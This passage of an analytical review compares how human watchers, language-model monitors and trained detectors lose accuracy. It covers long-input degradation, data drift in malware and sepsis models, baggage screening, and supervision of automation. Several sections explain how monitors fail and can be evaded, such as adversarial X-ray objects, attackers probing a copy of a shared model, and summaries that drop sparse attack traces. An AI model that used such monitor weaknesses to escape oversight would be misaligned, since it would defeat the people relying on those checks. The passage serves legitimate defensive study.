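Statements that competed with the evidence did far more damage. When Liu filled the space with codes for other words and rival codes for the same word, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. The rival codes caused almost all the harm. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97 to 100 percent without a rival code and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. The share of attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost, while input length explained 2 to 8 percent.

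This is a strong objection to the hidden-filler experiment, at least for looking things up. It is weaker against the rest of Du and colleagues' case, because their essays and spaces were visible. Liu also found that 4,096 tokens of spaces cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on multiple-choice problems from 59 to 36 percent, which weakens the objection further. Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters, apart from one used to repeat the earlier experiment, and Liu did not alter attention directly, so the link between attention and accuracy is a correlation. Most likely, neutral text does little harm when a model only has to find something, but length can still reduce accuracy when the model has to reason.

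Even if competition from similar entries causes all the errors, a monitor may still decline during a watch, because a longer history contains more of those entries. In Liu's test, the average number of competing codes rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to about 50 at 32,768. Similarly, a server log gains a line each time a machine reports its status, so after a week the machine's current status line competes with thousands of outdated ones.

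### Newer models and longer inputs

In tests of larger models, the losses have often been big, but they are shrinking quickly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. In its retrieval test, a model must find one particular item among several similar ones in a long conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 out of 100 on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but 47 on all inputs up to a million. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50.

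Those averages understate the drop because each longer average includes the shorter inputs. By the benchmark's formula, inputs above 128,000 tokens make up about 88 percent of the longer average, so GPT-5.2 must have averaged about 42 on them and Gemini about 45. When an input exceeds a model's limit, the test cuts out the middle. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a personal survey of the field, lists GPT-5.2's limit as 256,000 tokens, so part of its drop may simply be because some answers were in text it never received.

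Models also differ widely. Between the two ranges, the overall score in ATLAS fell by 24 percent on average, but by 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists a March 2026 score of 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens on a retrieval test with eight similar items. Willison reported on his weblog that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million on OpenAI's own eight-item test. OpenAI has since released a newer version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

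So some language models can keep track of long inputs, but a score of 96 percent on this test does not guarantee similar results on harder work. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, but that their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. The comparison did not include Astra.

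### Tests that resemble a watch

Needle-in-a-haystack tests differ from monitoring in two ways. The test question describes what to find, whereas a monitor has to check every entry against a general instruction. The needle is also nearly always present, so the tests show how often a model misses it but don't give the proper false-alarm rate needed to calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c).

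In *Context Rot*, when distractors were present, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. If this carried over to monitoring, the Claude models would tend to miss signals silently and the GPT models would tend to raise false alarms, although both had failed to find the same sentence.

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues looks more like Mackworth's clock. Models had to copy a text that repeated one word between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere in it, such as "apples" among "apple". They copied longer texts less accurately. But there was always one odd word, so it made up 4 percent of the shortest texts and 0.01 percent of the longest. Because length and rarity changed together, the experiment can't separate a decline over the input from something like the low-prevalence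 effect.

Comparing positions within texts of the same length avoids that problem. Models were more likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came early, which is consistent with a decrement. But placing the word correctly also requires reproducing the exact number of words before it, which is harder at word 9,000 than at word 90. The scoring was also better suited to copying than to detection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word without copying the text. Hong and colleagues excluded those replies, which would have counted as hits in a watchkeeping task.

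A decline can also appear in very short inputs. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tested models on the n-back task, a human memory test that asks whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. With n set to 2, Gemma 2 27B began by comparing letters two places apart, but halfway through the 24 letters it had shifted towards comparing adjacent ones. Llama 3.1 70B followed the rule throughout. Input length is a poor explanation for the shift, because 24 letters take up very little of a context window. Perhaps an early mistake stayed in the input and served as an example for the next answer.

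*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that errors build on each other. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 repeated one simple operation many times in a reply, such as replacing each letter with the next in the alphabet. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

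In one of their formulas, the share of answers that are entirely correct is exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)), where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the initial error rate, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. If β₀ is 0.01 percent and α is 1.03, a model would get 98 percent of 50-step answers entirely right, 83 percent of 100-step answers, and fewer than one in a thousand 200-step answers. If errors were independent and the model still got 98 percent of 50-step answers right, it would get 92 percent of 200-step answers right.

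This matters for a monitor that writes a verdict on every event in one long reply. But Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, so their results do not show that step 200 is less reliable than step 1 of the same answer. A longer task might instead make every step less reliable.

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes a way to detect such trouble while a model is running. Its "fatigue" index combines falling attention to the original prompt, drift in the model's internal representations and unusual uncertainty about the next token. The name comes from human psychology, but the index measures changes within one run, in models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. If a monitor's attention to the prompt fades, it might gradually stop applying its users' definition of a signal.

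Mao's experiment had three small models repeatedly call a software tool and varied how often it failed, from one call in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest when one call in 20 failed, averaging 28 words, and levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. The models also differed in whether they recognised a failure as unusual.

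These measure how much a model writes about a failure, and a model can detect a failure well but explain it briefly. Mao did not record hits and false alarms trial by trial. The experiment also summarised earlier history to keep the input short, which removes the most likely cause of a decline.

A proper test would keep prevalence fixed and place the same signal at event 100 in some runs and at event 10,000 in others. Researchers would do each run twice, once with earlier events accumulating in the model's input and once with a fresh input for every event. If the hit rate fell later in the run only when events accumulated, the accumulated history would be the cause. Researchers would need about 500 signals, half early and half late, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 85 to 75 percent. They could also reset the model to exactly the same starting point as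 often as they liked, which is impossible with a person.

### Minutes, tokens and fresh starts

A person's decline depends mainly on how long they have been watching, while a language model's depends mainly on what is in its input. Suppose each event takes 50 tokens and the model keeps every event in its input. At 30 events a minute, the input reaches 128,000 tokens in 85 minutes, but at one event a minute it takes almost 43 hours. A half-hour pause in the stream lets a person recover but leaves the model's input unchanged.

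| | Cause of decline | Unit | Misses | False alarms | What restores performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human watcher | Changes in attention, effort or expectations | Minutes on task | Rise, mostly early | Often fall | Rest or an interruption |
| Patriot at Dhahran | Growing clock error | Hours since restart | Tracking fails after about 20 hours | No figures | A reboot of 60 to 90 seconds |
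| Language model with a growing input | Competing text, and sometimes length itself | Tokens in the input | Rise on many tasks, depending on model and content | Rarely measured | A fresh or shorter input |
| Fixed model judging items separately | None within the watch | None | Constant | Constant | Nothing to restore |

Hong and colleagues asked models 306 questions about past conversations, and every model did much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence and then answer from that alone, which improved its score on a long-input benchmark by up to 4 percent.

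Both methods require the monitor to identify the relevant parts of the history, which it often can't do until the signal is complete. OpenAI describes using compaction in long coding sessions, where the model replaces its earlier work with a summary. It says Astra adds a new way to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. A summary keeps only what seemed important at the time. If it records ten quiet hours and omits one failed login in each, the monitor has a short input again but can no longer detect an attacker who tries one password an hour.

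## Drift and unfamiliar signals in machine monitors

A fixed model that judges each item separately performs the same in its hundredth hour as in its first, but only while the mix of items stays the same. Over months or years, the mix usually changes. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. Unlike the vigilance decrement, drift doesn't depend on how long the monitor has been running. A model switched off for two years would be as out of date as one that ran throughout, and pausing or restarting either one wouldn't help.

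### What can change at a checkpoint

Suppose an airport's classifier flags 85 percent of bags containing a threat and 5 percent of harmless bags. Here x is the X-ray image of a bag, and y is the correct label, threat or harmless.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes if the airport buys a scanner that shows steel in a different shade. The same knife in the same bag then produces an image unlike those in the training data, so the classifier may miss it. New gadgets in passengers' luggage also change the inputs, but they may cause false alarms instead of misses.

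The share of bags that contain threats, P(y), can change while threats and harmless bags each look as they did before. The hit rate and false-alarm rate then stay the same, but the share of flagged bags that contain threats changes. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, about 15 percent of flagged bags do. If only one in 1,000 does, less than 2 percent of flagged bags do.

P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, changes when the correct label for the same image changes. If the airport lifts its ban on large bottles of water, the classifier will keep flagging them because they look the same as before.

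These changes can overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in the share of threats also changes the probability that a particular image shows one. If a bag with a threat is 99 times as likely as a bag without one to produce a certain image, that image has a 50 percent chance of showing a threat when one bag in 100 contains one, but only a 9 percent chance when one in 1,000 does. The airport can correct for this using only the new share of threats, whereas a new rule about bottles requires it to relabel images.

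A signal type absent from training is a separate problem from drift, because the classifier can miss it on its first day in service. If only one bag in a million contains a new type of weapon, the overall distribution of images hardly changes. Deceptive inputs are a third problem. They are designed to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and may hide a type of weapon that it normally detects well.

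| Problem | Example | Evidence available without true answers | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change, P(x) | A new scanner | New images differ from old ones | Adapt the model to the new images |
| Share of threats changes, P(y) | Threats become ten times as common | The share of flagged bags changes | Adjust the threshold |
| Meaning changes, P(y\|x) | The airport permits large bottles | None in the images | Relabel and retrain |
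| Unfamiliar signal | A weapon of a new type | Perhaps an unusual image | Add examples of the new type |
| Deceptive input | An object designed to look harmless to the model | Often none | Train on such objects, or add a different kind of check |

### How much accuracy models lose

Models of many ordinary processes get worse with age. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flights and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it at a random later date. Prediction errors grew with the model's age in 91 percent of the 128 pairs, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

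Some models stayed accurate for years, while others trained on the same data failed suddenly after a good first year. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain why models become less accurate over time, and that the true causes lie in the models. This goes too far if it means that a model can get worse even when the data don't drift. A fixed model's average error depends only on how often each combination of input and right answer occurs, so it can't rise unless those frequencies change. The results better support the narrower claim that the same small change in the data raises some models' error much more than others'.

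Ageing also sometimes reverses. Several models' errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could get worse for months and then recover without anyone adjusting it.

These models predicted quantities such as the next day's temperature, so the results don't give a miss rate for rare signals. Malware detection is closer to a watchkeeper's task, since a detector picks out harmful programs from a stream of mostly harmless ones. Researchers used to test detectors by mixing programs from all periods at random, which let a detector train on programs newer than those it was tested on.

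Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this had flattered two well-known detectors. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines recall R, another name for the hit rate, with precision P, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The two detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test apps came from the same mix of periods, but only 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years.

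An unrealistically high share of malware can hide such a loss. When malware made up 90 percent of both the training and test apps, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with the apps in the correct time order. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, so the high scores are almost no evidence that the detectors can tell malware from safe apps. With 10 percent malware, flagging every app would score only 0.18.

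A much longer test shows that the problem persists. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on the first year and tested them on later ones. One standard method, using features that can be read without running the app, had an F1 score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025. The decline was not steady, as scores varied widely between years and some detectors did slightly better in the latest period than in the middle one.

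The F1 score alone can't show whether a detector has lost sensitivity or has a threshold that no longer suits the data. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) helps to distinguish these two problems because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random piece of malware gets a higher score than a random harmless app. The same detector's AUC fell from 0.98 on the 2014 apps to 0.84 on those from 2018 onwards. If the scores for malware and for harmless apps were normally distributed with equal variance, d′ would have fallen from about 3.0 to 1.4.

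So the detector had lost sensitivity, but a better threshold might have recovered some of its F1 score. With a d′ of 1.4, the best threshold would give an F1 of about 0.77 if half the apps were malware, and 0.45 if a tenth were.

A detector can become less accurate because harmless inputs change, even if the signals it looks for don't. In one of the views of apps that Kamol and colleagues studied, which describes how an app's functions call each other, harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had. A detector can raise false alarms on these changed apps even if it still recognises all the old malware.

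A monitor that doesn't learn from old labelled examples may lose accuracy more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) presents a system of cooperating AI agents that runs an app and judges its behaviour without training on labelled malware. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the system's accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent, while the accuracy of a detector trained on pre-2017 apps fell from 92 to 62 percent. But Moirae detected only about 77 percent of the malware from 2021, partly because some apps did nothing harmful while it was observing them.

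The comparison may also favour Moirae. If the general-purpose models it uses were trained on text written after 2021, they could have learnt about the malware in the test, which the older detectors could not. A stricter test would use only apps that appeared after the models' training ended.

### Sepsis alerts and other clinical models

Hospitals use similar models to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes how one widely used sepsis model issued more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. The increase alone doesn't show which kind of drift was responsible. More patients may have had sepsis, or patients without sepsis may have started to resemble those with it.

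Researchers who follow clinical models over time therefore need more than one measure. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* uses both the AUC and calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives a group of patients a 20 percent risk and 40 percent of them fall ill, its calibration is poor, even if it still ranks patients in the right order. Adjusting the predicted risks can repair calibration, but it can't restore a lost ability to distinguish patients who will fall ill from those who won't.

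Using a model at a different hospital can reduce its performance, much as using it at a later date can. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), sepsis models trained on one intensive-care database had an AUC 0.11 lower on patients in Berlin when predicting six hours ahead, and 0.08 lower when predicting one hour ahead.

If a model's AUC fell by 0.11, from 0.85 to 0.74, and the hospital kept its false-alarm rate at 10 percent, the hit rate would drop from about 57 to 36 percent. This assumes that scores for cases and non-cases follow normal curves with equal spread. The Berlin result shows how much a model's performance can depend on local patients and records, but not how fast performance declines over time in one place.

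The correct label for the same patient data can also change, which is drift in P(y|x). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluates one model against three definitions of sepsis, which differ in the signs they require and in how they date its onset. If a hospital switches from one definition to another, a correct alert can become a false alarm, or an early alert can become a late one, with no change in the patient.

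Tests at installation can't detect any of these changes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* used data from immediately after each hospital began using the new model. Such data can show whether a model works in its new setting, but a hospital would need to repeat the test to learn whether it still works two years later.

### Noticing drift when true answers come late or never

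The surest way to detect drift is to compare the monitor's answers with the correct ones, but those may not be known for a long time, or ever. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus programs' verdicts on whether an app is malware take about a year to become stable. Airport staff may never learn that a bag that passed screening contained a weapon.

Owners can instead watch for changes in the inputs. For each feature, Kamol and colleagues calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the feature's cumulative distribution in 2013 and in a later year. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For features describing function calls, the average statistic rose from 0.0006 within the 2013 data to 0.14 by 2025.

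A large change in the inputs is a reason to check a model, but not proof that it has failed. Vela and colleagues found models whose accuracy hardly changed for years while the data drifted. Retraining after every such change would often be unnecessary.

The share of items that the monitor flags is also easy to watch. If p is the share of threats, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the monitor flags a share

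q = pH + (1 − p)F

The airport's classifier, with H at 85 percent, F at 5 percent and one threat per 100 bags, flags 5.8 percent of bags. If that rises to 7 percent, threats may have increased to 2.5 percent of bags, or the share of threats may be unchanged and the false-alarm rate may have risen to 6.2 percent. Both explanations fit the flag rate equally well, so staff would have to search some of the flagged bags to find out which is right.

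Some drift changes neither the inputs nor the flags. When the airport permits large bottles, passengers may pack as before, so the images and the classifier's answers stay the same, but more of the answers are wrong. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a similar problem in hospitals, where indirect monitoring can miss drift that matters to patients, and direct monitoring needs outcomes that the hospital may not have.

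Old records with known outcomes can at least show which indirect measures are worth watching. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* uses intensive-care records to test whether shifts in the data are associated with changes in how well models predict death.

An airport could also check whether the classifier was right about some bags by searching a random sample of those it passes. Staff would have to open about 630 of these bags to find one missed threat if there were one threat per 100 bags, and more than six million if there were one per million.

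Inserting fictional threats would be much cheaper, since the airport already knows where it has inserted them. It would reveal a drop in detection after a scanner change, provided the fictional images matched what the new scanner produces. But it could test detection only of threats that someone had thought to put in the library.

### What retraining repairs and what it can break

Kamol and colleagues tested a method that chose 400 apps each month, obtained their true labels and retrained the detector. Using features read without running the apps, the detector had an F1 score of 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on those from 2018 to 2025. The last score is about twice that of the unadapted detector for the same period, but the two used different learning methods, so retraining may not account for the whole gain.

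The gain could be smaller in practice. The researchers took their labels from antivirus results, which can take a year to settle. A company that retrained each month would have to wait for the results to settle or use less reliable labels for its newest apps.

New labels don't guarantee success either. CADE, a method for detecting samples that don't resemble the training data, did far worse in the same comparison, with its score falling from 0.92 to 0.21. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 work, also warns that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

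Part of the difficulty is deciding how much history to train on. Vela and colleagues trained the same kind of model on either three months or a full year of weather data, and the shorter history produced larger seasonal errors. A long history covers every season but includes more outdated examples. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learnt earlier while adapting to new data. A monitor could then miss a type of weapon that hasn't appeared recently.

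Retraining can even strengthen a blind spot if the airport labels bags carelessly. Suppose staff search only the bags that the classifier flags and record all the others as harmless. Each bag with a missed weapon then enters the next training set labeled as harmless, so the more often the classifier misses a type of weapon, the more mislabeled examples of it the training set contains.

*AEGIS* describes one safeguard against bad updates. Before release, the system tests each retrained sepsis model on a fixed set of 4,067 patients and rejects any model that detects less than 65 percent of the sepsis cases. It also calculates how far the new data have drifted. A fixed test helps catch a model that has become worse at detecting earlier cases. But the test becomes outdated as patients change, and it could reject a model that does better on today's patients because it does worse on earlier ones.

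### Unfamiliar scanners and unfamiliar threats

X-ray scanners differ enough that a detector trained on images from one can do badly on images from another, even when the kinds of object are the same. Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) trained a detector on one set of baggage images and tested it on another in *ALDI-ray*, using three sets with ten types of item. They measured mean average precision, which summarises how accurate the detector's flags are as its threshold is loosened to catch more items, averaged over the types of item. The detector must also mark roughly where each item is. A score of 40 therefore doesn't mean the detector finds 40 percent of items.

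The average score over the six possible pairs was 40.2. The researchers then adapted the detector using unlabelled images from the second set. One copy of the model made predictions on lightly altered images, and another learnt to reproduce those predictions on heavily altered versions. This raised the average to 56.4 with the same underlying network and to about 72 with a newer one.

After the adaptation, the score for knives rose from 16.5 to 41.4, but the score for umbrellas fell from 85.2 to 77.1. An airport that looked only at the average would not notice that one type of item had become harder to find. The experiment also did not include a detector trained and tested on the same scanner, so it shows how much the adaptation helped but not how much the change of scanner had lowered the scores.

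*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), a broader comparison, gives a rough idea of how much a change of scanner lowers detection scores. Ten detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the images came from different domains, and between 0.71 and 0.93 on five other datasets. The datasets also differ in their items and clutter, so not all of the gap comes from the scanners. The three detectors with parts designed specially for X-rays had the lowest scores on the cross-domain images. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) still describes reliable performance across scanners as a critical challenge.

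A new type of threat is harder to deal with than a new scanner. An ordinary detector learns a fixed list of items and treats everything else in a bag as background. If nobody labelled a certain weapon in the training images, the detector has not learned to distinguish it from a harmless item such as a hairdryer. The detector may still flag the weapon if it happens to resemble a listed item.

Open-vocabulary detectors are designed to work without a fixed list of objects by matching images to words. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) adapts CLIP, a model that learnt to match ordinary pictures with text, so that it can look for prohibited items absent from its X-ray training data. An airport could start looking for a newly banned object by naming it. This does little against a weapon nobody has thought of, because someone has to supply the name.

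Another approach is to flag anything that looks unfamiliar. A simple version measures how far an image lies from everything in the training data and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. When threats are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If such a system flagged 95 percent of unfamiliar weapons and just 1 percent of harmless bags, and one bag in a million contained an unfamiliar weapon, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each weapon it found.

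Some dangerous objects look familiar. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* explains that people build improvised bombs from readily available parts, sometimes inside a laptop or phone. These bombs lack the single, well-defined shape of a gun and can closely resemble a harmless device. An alarm for unusual images might miss such a laptop and go off for an odd but innocent gadget.

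People can also deceive machine monitors deliberately. *CRaFT-XDet* describes X-Adv, a method that models how materials absorb X-rays and uses this to design solid objects that make leading detectors fail. Retraining on those objects may help, but an attacker can then look for weaknesses in the retrained model. Ordinary drift, such as that caused by a new scanner, is easier to deal with because nobody is designing it to defeat the software.

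### How screeners do on threats they have not trained on

People also miss more threats when the objects are new to them. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* explains that screeners learn to recognise threats by storing visual memories of them and comparing what they see with those memories.

In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested 31 certified screeners on 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. Half of the prohibited items came from the screeners' training system, and the others were new. The researchers analysed the 21 screeners who changed how readily they reported threats when asked to.

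| | Hits on trained items | Hits on new items | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening as at work | 79% | 58% | 9% |
| Passing a bag only if every object is recognisably harmless | 90% | 71% | 25% |

When screeners worked as usual, they missed 42 percent of the new items, twice their miss rate for trained ones. Their d′ was 2.25 for trained items and 1.63 for new ones. Sterchi and colleagues argue that d′ is unreliable here because the evidence from threats varies more than the evidence from harmless bags, but an alternative measure that allows for this showed a similar gap.

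The second instruction asked screeners to do what a machine does when it raises an alarm for anything unfamiliar. It raised hits on new items by 13 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms by 16 points and slowed screeners down. Training might make this approach more practical. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted objects instead of threats, and could then search simulated baggage effectively for threats that were hard to predict.

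The comparison between trained and new items used only 16 objects of each kind, and the new ones may have been harder to see for reasons unrelated to training. In a second experiment, 122 screeners found 70 percent of items absent from their training, with 7 percent false alarms. They found only 58 percent in the first experiment, so detection depends heavily on which objects are used.

These figures don't show that people are better than machines at detecting unfamiliar threats. Most of the new items were unfamiliar examples of familiar categories, such as an unusual knife, whereas an ordinary detector may be shown items from a category that isn't on its list. The screeners also knew they were in a test where half the bags contained a threat, and would probably miss more at a checkpoint, where threats are rare.

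The machine studies report mean average precision instead of hits at a fixed false-alarm rate, so their results can't be compared directly with those of human screeners. A fair test would give screeners and detectors the same images, leave the same objects out of their training, and compare their hits at equal false-alarm rates. It would also include new kinds of threat. Screeners might do better on those because they can reason about what an object is for, but existing studies haven't tested this.

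### When every checkpoint has the same blind spot

Suppose an attacker takes identical weapons through three checkpoints, each of which misses such items 30 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three attempts succeed 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. Suppose instead that all three checkpoints run the same model, which always detects 70 percent of weapon types and never detects the other 30 percent. All three attempts then succeed 30 percent of the time, because all three checkpoints give the same result.

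Real models probably fall between these extremes. If the model misses a quarter of weapon types 90 percent of the time and the rest 10 percent of the time, its average miss rate is still 30 percent. All three attempts would succeed about 18 percent of the time.

Although sharing a model is worse by some measures, it lowers the chance that at least one of the three weapons gets through, from 66 percent with independent checkpoints to 30 percent when the checkpoints share the all-or-nothing model. The average number of successes is 0.9 in both cases. If a single success would be a disaster, the shared system is safer against an attacker who chooses a weapon at random.

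But an attacker may not choose a weapon at random. Someone who can practise on a copy of the model can discard the weapons it detects and keep one that it misses, which will pass every checkpoint that uses that model. Practising against one checkpoint is much less useful if its misses are due to chance, or if the next checkpoint uses a different model.

Human screeners' misses aren't fully independent either. Two people reading the same mammogram tend to miss the same faint cancers, and if an airport trains all its screeners with one library of images, they will all lack practice with the same objects. An airport that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore lose less than the difference between 2.7 and 30 percent suggests.

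Detectors trained on different kinds of data may have less similar blind spots. Kamol and colleagues trained three detectors with the same learning method, each on a different view of the apps. As the detectors aged, they increasingly made different mistakes. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.77 on apps from 2014 to below zero on apps from 2024.

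That is only indirect evidence, because the measure includes agreement about harmless apps as well as malware, and doesn't show how often all three missed the same threat. Combining the views raised one standard method's F1 score from 0.36 to 0.48 on apps from 2018 to 2025, but didn't improve it on apps from 2016 and 2017. These comparisons use the combination that did best in each test, so they overstate the benefit for someone who has to choose a combination in advance.

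The main reply to the worry about shared blind spots is that once engineers have taught the model to recognise a new weapon, they can install the update at every checkpoint. An airport has to train its screeners one by one, and Sterchi and colleagues' results suggest that each screener may need practice with something close to the actual object.

A known weakness is faster to repair when every checkpoint uses the same model, but someone must first discover the miss, which is easier when the checkpoints vary. In the example with three attempts, independent checkpoints would catch at least one of the weapons 97 percent of the time, which would alert the others. Checkpoints with the shared model would catch one only 70 percent of the time.

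Updates can also arrive too late, as the Patriot's did at Dhahran. If an update stops the model from detecting an older weapon, every checkpoint will start missing that weapon at once. An airport network could limit that risk by installing the new version at a few checkpoints first and keeping the old version elsewhere until the new one has detected older threats just as reliably.

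## People who supervise a machine monitor

An airport can have a person check the bags its classifier passes, to catch threats it missed. That person is again watching for rare signals, and the classifier's misses are rarer than the original threats. If one bag in 1,000 contains a threat and the classifier flags 85 percent of threats and 5 percent of harmless bags, about one in 6,300 of the bags it passes contains a missed threat. If engineers improve the classifier to flag 99 percent of threats, the figure falls to about one in 95,000, which makes the person's watch harder.

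### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. These usually include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

She gave three reasons why this is a bad division of labour, and only the first depends on the vigilance decrement. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

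This overstates what Mackworth found, since his watchers still reported most of the double jumps after half an hour. Bainbridge's conclusion is more plausible for a plant where nothing goes wrong for months, because signals there are rarer than in any laboratory watch.

Her second reason applies even to an operator who has just started watching. A computer can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should determine which decisions to accept.

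The third reason is that watching does not maintain the skills needed to take over. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has had no such preparation, and probably has to deal with an unusual fault as well.

She also doubted some obvious remedies. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more signals to find, but they would stop trusting it. Checking everything can also make performance worse. She cited a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

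Bainbridge preferred machines that fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to monitor their own variables for unusual changes. She also suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

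Bainbridge's argument included little direct evidence of how well people notice an automatic system's failures. Parasuraman, who had earlier studied when sensitivity falls during a watch, measured this with several collaborators.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in an aircraft's tanks, and supervised an automatic system that watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved from its normal position. Usually the system showed a red light and corrected the fault. When it failed to, the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

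For half the participants, the system caught a constant number of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, either 14 or nine. For the others, the number alternated between 14 and nine from block to block. Everyone worked four 30-minute sessions, and the system stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes.

People whose system varied soon got better at catching its failures, and detected more than 80 percent of them after the fourth block. The detection rate stayed low among those whose system was constant. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. When the system stopped working, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

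Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in 40 people, with a substantial gap after about 20 minutes. They also found that people who had only the gauges to supervise detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

That result separates the effect from the vigilance decrement, because people did badly only when they had other work, while Mackworth's watchers got worse with nothing to watch but the clock. The gap also seems to have grown largely because the group with the varying system improved. The researchers called the effect complacency and suggested that people form a fixed idea early on of a machine that always behaves the same way, and stop questioning it.

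Rarity doesn't easily explain the result either. In the constant group, some people had two failures to catch in each block and others had seven, yet the researchers found no significant difference between them. This is weak evidence, because each subgroup had very few people, and a person with two failures per block could only score 0, 50 or 100 percent.

The word "complacency" is also debatable. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, and someone with three jobs should look less often at the one that a machine mostly handles. To show that people checked too little, researchers would need to work out how often participants should have checked. But the constant group did no better at tracking or fuel management, so neglecting the gauges brought no visible benefit.

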